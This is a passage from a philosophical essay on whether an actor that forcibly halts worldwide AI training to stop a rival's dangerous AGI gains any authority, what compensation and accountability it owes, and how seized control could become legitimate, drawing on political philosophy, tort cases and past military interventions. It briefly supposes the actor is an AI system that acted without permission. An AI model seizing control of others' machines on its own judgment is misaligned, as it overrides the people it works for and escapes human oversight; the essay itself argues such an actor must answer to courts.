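Even if everyone must do what the actor says, it doesn't follow that the actor has a right to command them. *Political Authority and Political Obligation* (Perry 2012) calls this the "reverse entailment problem". If a government has legitimate authority, its subjects have an obligation to obey the law. But they could have that obligation even if the government had no authority, so a philosopher who has established the obligation still has to show that the government has the power to create duties.

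*Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law* (Dagger, 2018) describes two imaginary legal systems that Perry uses as examples. In one, the law forbids only murder, robbery, fraud and other things that people already have a duty to avoid. In the other, every breach of the law sets a bad example, so people have at least some duty to follow every law. In both systems people ought to do whatever the law says, but this does not show whether the lawmakers have a right to rule.

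The actor's announcement is like a very short version of the legal system that only repeats existing duties:

1. Everyone already had a duty not to build an AGI that may kill people.
2. The actor's order forbids only that.
3. So everyone has a duty to do what the order says, and would have had it if the actor had kept quiet.
4. Therefore this duty is no evidence that the actor can create duties.

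Dagger defends the traditional view that authority and obligation go together, and makes three objections to Perry. The first is that real legal systems are nothing like Perry's examples, because their laws also solve coordination problems and take sides on controversial questions such as capital punishment. The second is that the examples show only that the problem can arise, not that it must. The third is that the people in the examples lack a duty to obey the law simply because it is the law, which is the only kind of duty the traditional view is about. These may be good replies for states, but they do not help the actor, because its order only repeats a duty people already have, and by Dagger's standard that is not a duty to obey.

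An order can change what someone ought to do even when the person giving it has no authority. David Estlund imagines a brutal dictator whose petulant child tells a minister to leave the palace. If the minister stays, the dictator will take out his anger on the population. The minister ought to leave, though he would have had no reason to if the child had said nothing. Maring (2016), in *What's the Problem with Political Authority?*, points out that a machine that would hurt people unless the minister left would give him the same reason to leave. The minister already had a duty to save innocent people when he easily could, and the child's order only changed what he must do to save them.

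The actor could be in the child's position. Suppose a government trusts the actor's warnings so much that it will bomb any data centre the actor names, and the actor names the weather institute's by mistake. The institute should switch off its machines, because a bombing would endanger people who live nearby. It would have the same duty if a faulty alarm had identified it as a target, so the actor has great power but no authority.

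Small mistakes are a good test of whether someone has a duty to obey. A review of Perry's paper on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, explains Estlund's view that people must tolerate a genuine authority's smaller errors, although a massive error can release them. They must carry out an order even if they know a harmless way to serve the order's purpose better. Suppose the actor orders companies to cut the power to their chips, and one company knows that disconnecting its chips from each other would be just as safe and would let it keep using them for small jobs. If the actor had authority, the company would still have to cut the power. Because the actor has none, the company may disconnect its chips instead, as long as that really is as safe.

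The actor's lack of authority also affects who has to answer for the results. Owens argues in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that when people obey a binding command, responsibility for their compliance passes to their superior. Suppose the actor tells a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines without warning, and a hospital loses its appointment system. The company cannot defend itself by saying that it was following orders, because nobody had the authority to give it any. It has to show that the danger justified such a sudden shutdown.

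The actor's lack of authority doesn't entitle companies to ignore what it says. As Maring observes, ordinary people give one another reasons all the time. If an elderly shopper asks you to reach a box of cereal for her, it would be uncaring to refuse. If the actor asks the protein researchers to wait a week while it checks something, they may have a fairly strong reason to agree. But they are free to ask what it is checking and to refuse if the answer is poor.

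### Must others leave the actor alone?

An actor might give up any claim to obedience and ask only that people not interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker concept of political authority like this, in which people have a duty not to interfere with an authority but no duty to obey it. If people owed the actor this duty, it would seem wrong for a government to arrest the actor's staff or seize the equipment used to impose the halt.

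Adams, in *Institutional Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as only an institution's right to function without coercive interference. People disagree about which institutions do good, and no institution could achieve much if everyone felt free to break up the ones they disliked. So people need an undemanding standard for which ones to leave alone. An institution ordinarily has this right because its members are free to associate and follow rules they accept. It loses the right if it violates other people's rights badly enough. Adams thinks a golf club with a racist membership policy keeps the right, but the mob and the Ku Klux Klan do not, because they use violence to achieve their goals.

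On this account, nobody may break up the actor's organization for warning people about AGI, or even for claiming to rule the world. Adams notes that many religious groups claim moral authority over all human beings, and thinks they violate nobody's rights unless they force people to follow them. Halting other people's machines is coercion, which ordinarily does violate rights. Adams thinks an institution that forces people to follow its rules can be legitimate only if it is necessary for a morally mandatory goal, and perhaps not even then. Preventing extinction is surely such a goal, so the actor could meet this condition while nobody else was able to act, but not once governments could prevent extinction themselves.

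Even before then, the actor might not be protected from legal punishment. Adams says that an institution can lose its protection against punishment without losing its right to function. A court could therefore fine the actor or send its chief executive to prison, and leave the organization running.

Simmons offers the actor even less protection. When officers arrive, the actor might cite Simmons's principle against undermining justified institutions, but a justified halt does not make the organization behind it a justified institution. Simmons also describes a stricter version, which he does not prefer, under which we ought to leave other people's arrangements alone if they do no harm. That version does not protect the actor either, because the halt has harmed a great many people.

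Neither philosopher, then, gives the actor general protection from arrest. Disarming the actor is more complicated, because everyone might die if a government took its equipment while nothing else was keeping the rival's AGI switched off. That is an excellent reason to leave the equipment alone for now, but the government owes this restraint to the people in danger, not to the actor. Similarly, a homeowner should not take his own fire extinguisher from a trespasser who is using it to put out a fire, even if he wants the trespasser to leave. Once a government can keep the rival's AGI off by itself, it may take the actor's equipment. It would have good reason to, since an actor that kept the equipment could later halt anything else it disliked.

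### May owners fight back?

The owners of the halted machines may want to resist the actor themselves instead of waiting for the police. The rival has no good case for resisting, because the actor was defending people against the rival's project. The protein researchers have a much better case, since their run threatened nobody.

Philosophers who write about war discuss a harder version of the problem. Suppose a pilot fighting for a just cause is about to bomb a munitions factory. He knows the explosion will kill several innocent people in the village beside it, but the bombing is justified because destroying the factory will save far more people. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun and could shoot him down.

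In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that the pilot is not liable to attack, meaning that the villagers would wrong him by killing him. He holds that people become liable to defensive harm by being responsible for an unjustified threat, and the pilot's threat is justified. Uwe Steinhoff, who criticized McMahan's view in 2008, argues that the villagers may defend themselves because they have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The pilot may have a good enough reason to infringe that right, but that does not oblige them to let him.

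McMahan's view seems harsh on the villagers, though it does not rule out every defence of what they do, since people may sometimes be permitted to harm someone who is not liable. Steinhoff's view seems fairer to them, but under it the deaths of the pilot and the people his mission would save still count against shooting him down.

For the protein researchers, the stakes are much lower. Suppose they can save three months of work only by breaking some of the actor's equipment. On McMahan's view, doing so would wrong the actor. On Steinhoff's, they may break the equipment if the damage is proportionate to what they would lose, but they may not break anyone's arm. Neither view permits breaking the equipment if that would also release the rival's AGI, because the researchers would be risking everyone's lives to save a protein model. They may still protect their work in ways that harm nobody, such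 as keeping a copy of their results.

McMahan and Steinhoff would disagree less as time went on. If the actor learned that the protein run was harmless but still kept it off, the actor would no longer be justified, and McMahan, like Steinhoff, could allow proportionate resistance. McMahan could also allow it if the rival's AGI had been safe all along, because he thinks an attacker who makes a reasonable mistake may be blameless and still be liable to defensive harm.

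American law is closer to McMahan's view when somebody needs another person's property to survive. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family said that they had tied their boat to a private dock during a storm on Lake Champlain, and that the owner's servant had untied it. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that they could sue the dock's owner, because necessity had entitled them to stay. The protein researchers could object that this family had not damaged the dock, whereas they lost three months of work because of the actor. A case about another dock suggests that they should put up with the damage and ask the actor to pay for it.

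### Paying for the halt

On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew finished that night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and no tug would come for the ship. The crew kept it tied to the dock, replacing ropes as they wore out, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but upheld an award of $500 to the dock's owners because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. The court said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and driven it into the dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that the dock's owners had accepted the risk of storms when they agreed to let the ship use it.

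In a 1978 article, the philosopher Joel Feinberg describes a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is right to do this, but that she still infringes the owner's rights and owes him compensation. Phillip Montague objected in 1984 that she could owe compensation even if the owner had no right to keep her out, because it may be fair for her to pay for her own rescue.

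These explanations have the same implication for the hiker, but they differ on who should pay for the halt. If compensation is due because somebody infringed the owners' rights, the actor should pay, since it stopped the machines. If people should pay for their own rescue, everyone alive should pay, including the protein researchers.

In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California considered a rescue that benefited the public. John Geary, the chief magistrate of San Francisco, had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading through the city. The owners sued him for the goods they could have saved, and lost. The court thought that anyone could destroy property in such an emergency without having to pay for it, if the necessity was clear, and that the legislature could arrange for compensation. This rule is harder on owners than the one in *Vincent*, but a person who had to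 pay for every house he destroyed might not act to stop the fire.

Suppose the halt cost owners of harmless projects $40 billion. Paying that alone would bankrupt nearly any company, but divided among eight billion people it would be $5 each. It would be fairest for governments to share the cost, but the actor cannot arrange this itself because it has no authority to tax. It can keep accurate records of what it stopped, pay what it can afford, and ask governments to pay the rest. The rival should contribute more than others, since its project caused the emergency. If the actor is a company that gained customers while its competitors' machines were off, it should also give up the resulting profits, because they came at the expense of the people whose work it interrupted.

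### Explaining the halt and standing trial

Even if the protein researchers were paid, they would not know why they had to lose the work. Maring thinks moral equals have to answer one another's challenges, and that governments demean people when they expect obedience without answering theirs. The actor had no time to answer objections before the halt, so it should answer them afterwards. It should say what it knew about the rival's system, what else it considered doing, and why it stopped machines that turned out to be harmless. If some of the evidence might help another laboratory build the same AGI, the actor could show that part to independent experts, including some its critics choose, and publish their conclusions.

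An explanation is not enough if the actor itself judges whether it is adequate. A trial would let people who lost something question the actor's witnesses and see evidence it might prefer to withhold. Wynd Kaufmyn had to stand trial for helping to padlock one company's door, and it would be strange if an actor that had halted AI training worldwide owed less. The actor owes it to the people it affected, and to a court that has the authority it lacks, to stand trial.

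The actor may finish averting the immediate danger before it surrenders, just as a man who speeds to get a bleeding stranger to hospital may finish the journey before he stops for the police. It should not use this as an excuse to wait for years. The actor may also refuse to appear before a court that has already decided to convict it, perhaps because the rival's government appoints the judges, but it should then offer to appear before a fair court somewhere else.

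If the actor is an AI system, the people who built or deployed it would have to stand trial for what they did, since no court has a settled way to try the system itself. They should also preserve the system and its records for investigators to examine. If the system acted without permission, its makers may not be guilty of the halt, but they still have to explain how they lost control of it.

### Can an act be right and still deserve punishment?

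In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Before he can open negotiations, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital. Officials have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are, and they ask for permission to torture him. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings.

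Walzer thinks a politician may be right to do something and still be guilty of a serious moral wrong for doing it, which is what he means by dirty hands. A good politician would feel guilty, but Walzer thinks that feeling guilty is not enough. He admires Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose revolutionaries kill a Russian grand duke and accept that they should die for it. He says that if we could enforce moral rules against politicians, we would both honour and punish a politician who did wrong for a good purpose. Usually nobody punishes him, because he acted as an official.

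The same reasoning might apply to the actor. It took control of property that belonged to people who had done nothing wrong, and they still suffered losses even though it succeeded. Its hands are much cleaner than the politician's, because it tortured nobody and compensation can repair much of the damage. But it is not clear that money can make up for making a decision for everyone without the authority to do so.

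The main objection to punishing the actor is that punishment condemns what someone did. A judge who sends the actor's chief executive to prison is telling her that she should have done something else. He cannot honestly tell her that if he believes the only alternative was to let everybody die. On this view, even if she should regret the harm or try to repair it, she does not deserve to suffer for having acted rightly.

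Walzer could reply that she is being punished for wronging particular people, not for the halt as a whole. But she could not have prevented the catastrophe without wronging them, so the judge would still be punishing her for something she had to do. Punishing her might discourage other people from halting AGI when they should not, but then the court would be using her to warn others. The threat of prison would also deter people who are sincerely mistaken less than people who hope to profit, since someone who believes that everyone is about to die will probably accept a prison sentence.

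The objection seems right where the halt was justified and the actor did no unnecessary damage. A court could still declare that the actor had infringed people's rights, order it to pay compensation and take away its means of doing the same thing again. The court could do all this without saying that the actor should have let people die. The case for punishment is much stronger if the actor destroyed machines it could have paused, hid evidence of its mistakes or refused to give up control, because none of those acts was necessary to prevent the catastrophe.

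### Who owes what after the halt

In the running case, most duties are between the actor and people who lost something, or between everyone and the people still in danger. The table applies if the original halt was justified and nobody has since given the actor any authority.

| Who has the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| The rival laboratory | Everyone | To leave its AGI unfinished, whether or not the actor orders it to |
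| Owners of harmless projects | The actor | No obedience. McMahan's view forbids them to harm it while the halt is justified, and Steinhoff's allows proportionate resistance |
| Owners of harmless projects | Everyone | Not to release the rival's AGI while protecting their own machines |
| Governments | Everyone | To take over preventing the danger, and not to disarm the actor before they can |
| Governments and courts | The actor | A fair hearing, but no immunity from arrest |
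| The actor | Owners of harmless projects | To let them resume as soon as it knows they are harmless, and to help compensate them |
| The actor | Everyone | Its evidence, and answers to reasonable objections |
| The actor | A fair court with authority over the case | To appear for trial once the immediate danger has passed, and to accept the verdict |
| Everyone whom the halt saved | Owners of harmless projects | A share of the compensation, probably through taxes |

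## What happened when states intervened without authorization and then stayed or left?

States have several times used military force in another country without UN permission, claimed to be stopping something terrible, and then had to decide whether to stay. Other governments had to judge both the intervention and what followed. India left East Pakistan within months, Vietnam kept troops in Cambodia for a decade, NATO's members let the UN govern Kosovo, and the United States and Britain governed Iraq themselves.

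Under the UN Charter, a state may use force against another only in self-defence or with authorization from the Security Council. Five of the Council's fifteen members can each veto its decisions: the United States, Russia (the Soviet Union before 1991), China, Britain and France. Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, but on questions of war the Assembly can only make recommendations.

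### East Pakistan, 1971

In 1970 Pakistan consisted of two territories with India between them. That December the Awami League, a party from the east, won the national election. Officers from the west dominated the army, which attacked the east in March 1971 rather than let the League take power. Estimates of the dead run from tens of thousands to three million, and about ten million people fled to India. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization, found evidence of genocide, according to the Lemkin Institute's *1972 ICJ Report on Bangladesh*. India's victory in December 1971 ended the army's campaign, though Pakistan soon accused the victors of massacres too.

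India had no authorization from the Council. The United Nations' *Political and security questions*, a record of the year's debates, lists several justifications that India's representatives gave. They said that Pakistan had attacked India on 3 December, while Pakistan replied that Indian troops had been attacking since 21 November. They also said that driving ten million refugees into India was a kind of aggression. On 6 December India recognized the east as a new state, Bangladesh, and India's foreign minister later told the Council that this gave Indian troops a proper basis for their presence. India was therefore claiming to help a government that wanted its help, and did not claim that the rescue gave it a right to stay.

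The Pakistani forces in the east surrendered on 16 December. India said its troops would leave as soon as practicable but first had to protect their prisoners and prevent reprisals. The last contingent left on 15 March 1972, according to The Daily Star's *Indian Army withdraws from Bangladesh*. The Awami League, which had won nearly all of the east's seats in 1970, governed the new country.

Most states condemned the fighting while it lasted. The Soviet Union vetoed three draft Security Council resolutions that called for a ceasefire and withdrawal. On 7 December the General Assembly called for both by 104 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions. Its resolution did not name India as the aggressor, but most speakers said that one country's internal troubles were no pretext for another to intervene. The Soviet Union and its allies cast nine of the votes against, and India and its small neighbour Bhutan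 cast the other two.

Once India had withdrawn its troops, most of these governments accepted the result. Britain and the United States recognized Bangladesh within four months of the surrender. China vetoed Bangladesh's application to join the UN in 1972, but Pakistan itself recognized the new state in 1974, and Bangladesh joined the UN that year.

### Cambodia, 1979 to 1989

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 and killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a fifth of the population or more, through execution, starvation and overwork. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and took the capital on 7 January 1979, which ended the killing.

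Vietnam said that it was defending its border against Khmer Rouge raids, which had killed many Vietnamese villagers, and that Cambodian rebels had overthrown the regime themselves. It did not present the invasion as a rescue. In February 1979 it signed a friendship treaty with the government it had just installed, and cited the treaty as permission to keep its troops in Cambodia. This permission meant little, because any invader can get an invitation from a government it has appointed. India's claim to have been invited was more credible, since voters had chosen the Awami League a year before the Indian army arrived.

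Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia until September 1989. Vietnam had a reason to stay that India lacked. The Khmer Rouge had regrouped along the Thai border with Chinese and Thai help and might have returned to power. Former members of the Khmer Rouge led the new Cambodian government, which had Vietnamese advisers in its ministries. Of the four interventions, this one is the most like sustaining a halt against AGI, because the intervener had removed a real danger that could come back.

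Other states were not persuaded. In January 1979, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a draft calling on foreign forces to leave, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. France's representative said it was extremely dangerous to think that a detestable regime justified foreign intervention. In November the General Assembly called for withdrawal by 91 votes to 21. It had already voted 71 to 35 to let the Khmer Rouge's delegation keep Cambodia's seat. The Khmer Rouge held the seat throughout the occupation, from 1982 in a coalition with two non-communist groups.

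These votes partly reflected the Cold War, since China and the United States both wanted to weaken Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But many smaller states had a better reason. They did not want powerful neighbours choosing their governments. They were wrong to conclude that if Vietnam had no right to choose Cambodia's government, the Khmer Rouge must still be entitled to speak for Cambodia. They could have left Cambodia's seat empty. Similarly, if the actor in the running case has no right to rule, it doesn't follow that the rival laboratory regains a right to finish its AGI.

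In 1991 the Cambodian factions and other governments signed a peace settlement in Paris, under which a Supreme National Council represented the country while the UN prepared elections for 1993. Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016) records that British officials planning for Iraq later used this council as their model for an interim authority there. They liked that the council's decisions took effect unless the UN's representative objected.

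### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia. By late 1998, Serbian and Yugoslav forces fighting Albanian guerrillas had driven hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999, until those forces left the province. Serbian forces carried out by far the largest expulsions, of some 850,000 people, after the bombing had begun. Most of the refugees came home once it ended, but many Serbs and Roma then fled from revenge attacks. The expulsions during the bombing and the attacks after it make it harder to say how much harm NATO prevented than how much India or Vietnam did.

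NATO's members did not ask the Council to authorize the bombing, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. They cited earlier resolutions in which the Council had called the situation a threat to peace, and Britain argued that a state may use force in exceptional circumstances to avert a humanitarian catastrophe.

NATO peacekeepers entered Kosovo in June 1999 and were still there more than 25 years later, but NATO did not govern it. On 10 June, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The resolution authorized the peacekeepers and set up a UN administration, whose head could make laws and dismiss officials. Elected local institutions gradually took over, and in 2008 they declared independence, which Serbia and Russia do not recognize.

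In March, Russia proposed that the Council condemn NATO's bombing as a breach of the Charter, and lost by 12 votes to 3. In June it voted for Resolution 1244, which set up the administration that followed, without withdrawing its complaint about the bombing. The resolution contained no finding that NATO had acted lawfully.

In 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo gave the best-known judgement of the war, calling it "illegal but legitimate". The war was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission thought it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long oppression. According to SourceWatch's *Independent International Commission on Kosovo*, the Swedish prime minister, Göran Persson, started the commission, and its members sat in a personal capacity, not as judges or government delegates. Many governments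 disagreed with them. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected what it called the "so-called" right of humanitarian intervention.

By "legitimate", the commission meant something close to what Simmons means by "justified". It was judging a bombing campaign, and did not suggest that NATO had earned a right to rule Kosovo. (Applbaum's defence of some interventions that break legitimate international law has much the same structure.) RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that the commission wanted all the people of Kosovo to have a say in their political future, and wanted the UN to allow a referendum as soon as was prudent. The commission expected voters to choose some form of independence, but thought full independence impossible because Kosovo could not defend itself without NATO's troops. It did not conclude from this dependence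 that NATO should govern Kosovo.

### Iraq, 2003

The American and British governments said that Iraq was defying the UN Security Council by keeping programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Inquiry describes these programmes as "assumed", and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, so the main harm that the governments claimed to be preventing did not exist. The invasion ended the dictatorship of Saddam Hussein, who had killed a great many Iraqis, but the war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

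When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, they claimed to have the Security Council's authorization already, unlike NATO in Kosovo. Resolution 678, passed in 1990, had authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The two governments argued that Iraq had failed to take this opportunity and that the 1990 authorization was therefore in force again.

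Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, at first thought that invading Iraq required a further UN resolution. UK Human Rights Blog (2016) reports that he changed his mind because of the negotiating history of Resolution 1441, the unanimous opinion of the American government's lawyers, and the foreign secretary's views. By the end of February 2003 he thought there was a reasonable case that no further resolution was needed, though he conceded in his formal advice of 7 March that the wording of Resolution 1441 left the position unclear. The inquiry into the war did not rule on whether it was legal, but the magazine Legal Business quotes the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Chilcot, as saying that the way the government reached its legal view was "far from satisfactory".

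Jay Garner, the general in charge of the first American civil administration, expected it to run Iraq for 30 to 90 days. The Coalition Provisional Authority replaced it, and Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, led the new body for over a year. The occupation ended in June 2004, when he handed power to an appointed Iraqi government. Iraqis voted in January 2005, and American troops stayed until 2011 under arrangements with later Iraqi governments. The American rebuilding programme took nine years and cost about $60 billion, according to *Learning From Iraq*, an official review.

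France, Germany and Russia had opposed the invasion of Iraq, but on 22 May 2003 they voted for Resolution 1483, which the Security Council adopted by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent. The resolution recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with the responsibilities and obligations of occupiers under international law (ICRC, *UN Security Council Resolution 1483 (2003)*). It did not declare the invasion lawful, and in 2004 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said the invasion had been unlawful.

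### What an occupier may do

An occupier is a foreign army in actual control of a territory. Lawyers separate the rules about when a state may go to war from the rules about what it may do once it is fighting. The law of occupation belongs to the second group, so it applies in the same way whether or not the war was lawful. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg who tried German generals for crimes in occupied Greece and Yugoslavia held that the duties of occupier and inhabitants do not depend on whether the occupation is lawful. People need water, courts and police under any occupier, and if only lawful occupiers had duties, an aggressor could avoid those duties by admitting its aggression.

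The central rule, Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, requires an occupier to do what it can to restore order and keep people safe while "respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force". The occupier may impose a curfew or repair the power stations, but it generally may not replace the constitution or redesign the economy. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 also allows an occupier to make rules it needs for orderly government and its own security.

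An occupier gets real powers without anybody's consent. This is a weaker challenge than it looks to the view that authority has to come from consent or a public mandate, because the powers come from being in control, not from having been right to invade. A country that invades to stop a genocide gets no more of them than one that invades to steal a coalfield. The powers are also narrow. For example, the Hague Regulations forbid an occupier to make inhabitants swear allegiance to it. The American lawyer Richard Baxter argued in 1950 that international law lets an occupier punish disobedience without giving the inhabitants a duty to obey, which is close to the position Applbaum later described for governments.

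The actor in the running case is probably not an occupier, since it could switch off data centres without controlling any territory. The law of occupation was also not written for companies or AI systems. But the moral idea behind it is still useful, that someone who has taken control in an emergency may keep essential things working and should change as little as possible. By this standard, the actor might keep dangerous machines off for a while, but a permanent licensing system for research would be a new institution and would need another source of authority.

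### The test in Iraq

According to the Iraq Inquiry, British officials warned before the invasion was over that the American-led administration might soon want to abolish restrictions on private business, or make major changes to the trade rules and the state budget, which could exceed an occupier's rights under Article 43. The US Department of Defense thought it could carry out "thorough-going political and economic reform" even without a new Security Council resolution. Sir Michael Wood, who was the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer at the time, later told the inquiry that an occupier may make some changes for order and safety, but not wide-reaching reforms of government or the economy.

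The officials also predicted that the longer the administration stayed, the less legitimate Iraqis would think it, and the more pressure it would face to carry out reforms that the law did not allow. The British wanted to transfer power to Iraqis fairly rapidly, but the Americans wanted to keep considerable control over the ministries even after an Iraqi interim authority existed. The British thought this unlawful and impossible to sell politically. In the meantime, American officials would oversee each ministry, and the Americans understood the importance of calling them "advisers" instead of "shadow ministers".

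According to *Pillage Is Forbidden*, a critical article by Aaron Maté in The Nation, Bremer's administration laid off hundreds of thousands of Iraqi workers. It also barred senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public jobs, disbanded the army, and let foreigners fully own most kinds of Iraqi companies.

Resolution 1483 changed the legal position, though lawyers disagree about how much. In June 2003 the British government's legal advisers thought it authorized reforms beyond the Hague and Geneva rules, because it called on the occupiers to promote economic reconstruction, human rights and legal reform. Some of these reforms required coordination with the UN's representative or consultation with Iraqis. But the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1483 on the Rebuilding of Iraq* points out that the resolution also called on the occupiers to comply fully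 with the Hague and Geneva rules.

The table gives my reading of how four reforms fare with and without the resolution.

| Reform | Under the Hague and Geneva rules alone | With Resolution 1483 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Banning torture | Lawful, because an occupier may not torture anyone either | Lawful |
| Barring senior Ba'ath Party members from public jobs | Partly lawful, because an occupier may dismiss officials, but a ban by party rank reaches people who threaten nobody | Easier to defend as part of forming a representative government |
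| Disbanding the army | Defensible as disarming an enemy, but less so as abolishing a national institution | Still disputed |
| Letting foreigners own most kinds of company outright | Unlawful on Wood's view, because order and safety did not require it | Lawful only if "economic reconstruction" overrides the instruction to respect existing law |

The foreign ownership rule is the clearest test. Even if it had been excellent economic policy that would have made most Iraqis richer, Article 43 alone would not have authorized it, because the article does not give an occupier the job of choosing Iraq's economic policy. The same would have been true if the weapons had existed and the invasion had saved a million lives. To defend the rule, the occupiers had to point to the Council's resolution.

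A sceptic might object that the Security Council can't grant powers it doesn't have. Marten Zwanenburg (2004), in *Existentialism in Iraq*, notes that lawyers argued through the 1990s over the legal limits of the Council's sanctions without settling the question. Whether the Council can authorize an occupier to remake a country's economy is at least as hard a question. But even those who took the broadest view of its power to do so thought that the occupiers needed authorization.

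The Council also treated the arrangement as temporary. A draft resolution of October 2003, reproduced on the website Al-Bab, said that the occupiers' special powers would cease when an internationally recognized, representative government established by Iraqis took office. The Council adopted the same condition that month.

### Two judgements, not one

These cases support the claim that people can judge an intervention separately from the rule that follows it, because governments and lawyers have done so. Russia condemned the bombing of Kosovo but voted for the administration that came after it. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, then voted to recognize the occupiers' responsibilities. In the case of Bangladesh, most states called for India to withdraw, but many soon recognized the government that India's victory had brought to power. Cambodia is weaker evidence, because most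 states rejected both the invasion and the occupation.

These cases also suggest that the authority to govern afterward has come from a source other than the intervention's success. Bangladesh's first government relied on an election result, and Kosovo's administrators had a UN Security Council mandate. In Iraq, the occupiers relied on the law of occupation and then on Resolution 1483, until Iraqi governments took over. Vietnam's intervention in Cambodia had done more good than any of the others on most counts, but even after ten years of effective control, the government Vietnam chose did not hold Cambodia's seat at the UN. Whether these sources of authority were good enough is a question for theories of how a legitimate government can begin.

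Winning put the interveners in Kosovo and Iraq in a position to be given authority, but the authority itself came from the Council. A critic could say that this is too trusting, because the Council acted only after they had won, when it could not have removed them. On this view, success was the real source of authority, and the resolutions merely made it respectable. This is partly right, since nobody would have asked the Council to recognize the United States as an occupier if the invasion of Iraq had failed. But a man who breaks down his neighbour's door during a gas leak may also get the caretaker's job because he was there when the landlord needed somebody. His right to hold the keys still comes from the landlord, who could have chosen someone else or set conditions, and the Council did set conditions in Iraq.

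The criticism is much stronger when the intervener has a veto, as the United States and Britain do, because the Council can't easily refuse it a mandate or remove it later. A mandate obtained this way is better than none, but an actor that halted AGI and then pressed frightened governments to approve its rule could not treat their approval as freely given.

### How far the comparison goes

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they were not chosen at random. Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979, overthrew the dictator Idi Amin and kept troops there for about two years. Neither the Council nor the Assembly condemned Tanzania, though both debated Cambodia that year. Someone who had chosen Uganda instead of Cambodia might conclude that other states have little objection to a long stay.

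The two cases also differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. India left quickly, could leave an elected government in charge, and had no further danger to guard against. Vietnam stayed for ten years, installed a government of its own choosing, and faced an enemy that could return. If states treated the two results differently, the reason might be the length of the stay or the election. Alliances might also explain much of it, as the votes on East Pakistan and Cambodia suggest. A vote is evidence of what a government found it useful to say, and delegates who cite principle may have other motives.

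People also disagree about whether each of these acts was justified. The case for stopping the Khmer Rouge is very strong, the case for bombing Yugoslavia is reasonable but contested, and the main case for invading Iraq was false. Iraq therefore can't serve as an example of a justified act that gave no authority to rule. It illustrates only that the law of occupation applies whether or not an invasion was justified, not what a justified intervener would have been entitled to do.

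These interventions differ from halting AGI most in scale and timing. In East Pakistan, Cambodia and Kosovo, people were already dying or losing their homes, and refugees could describe what had happened to them. An actor who halts AGI would be acting on a prediction. Iraq was the only one of the four cases where the interveners relied mainly on a danger that had not yet appeared, and their evidence turned out to be wrong. That failure is a reason to let outsiders examine the evidence before anyone uses it to justify years of control, though one failure does not show that prevention is always unjustified.

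None of these interventions was worldwide, either. When India invaded East Pakistan, more than a hundred governments were neither fighting nor occupied, and could debate the war, send relief and decide whether to recognize the result. A halt on every large training run would affect nearly every government able to judge it. Some would have lost valuable projects, and others would be relieved that a rival had lost one. The Council might still issue a mandate, but it would be acting for states living under the halt.

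## How could control that began without authority become legitimate?

In his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume wrote that nearly every government he knew of began in usurpation or conquest. William the Conqueror took England by force in 1066, but few people think English law lacks authority today because of that. If a government can become legitimate despite how it began, the actor in the running case might hope that its control over AI could too.

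Suppose the halt has lasted two years and the actor wants to make its control legitimate. It could ask the companies it controls for their consent, ask governments to ratify what it has done, transfer its powers to a new body, or wait until everyone gets used to its control.

### Who would end up in charge?

If the companies freely consented, the actor itself would hold authority, which would satisfy even Simmons. But companies founded later would not have consented, so the actor would have to keep getting consent from new companies for as long as the halt lasted.

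Governments could ratify the halt on behalf of everyone in their territory, if they already have authority over those people. The authority would then belong to the governments, and the actor would work for them, like a private firm that runs a prison under contract. They could change its instructions or dismiss it. A government can delegate only the authority it has. If France and Japan approved the halt, the actor could enforce it there on their behalf, but would gain no authority in Brazil.

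The actor would have no authority of its own if it transferred its powers to a new international agency. It could give the agency its equipment, records and detection methods, but not a right to rule, because it has no such right. The agency would have to get its authority from the governments or peoples that set it up, as Kosovo's administrators got theirs from a UN mandate.

Gradual acceptance is the only route to legitimacy that could leave the original actor ruling everyone without anyone having decided that it should. Hume thought that subjects who at first obey a usurper out of fear may eventually regard his family as their lawful rulers. But people can get used to a ruler because they now share in its decisions or because they have stopped imagining alternatives, and only sharing in the decisions seems to give the ruler a right to rule.

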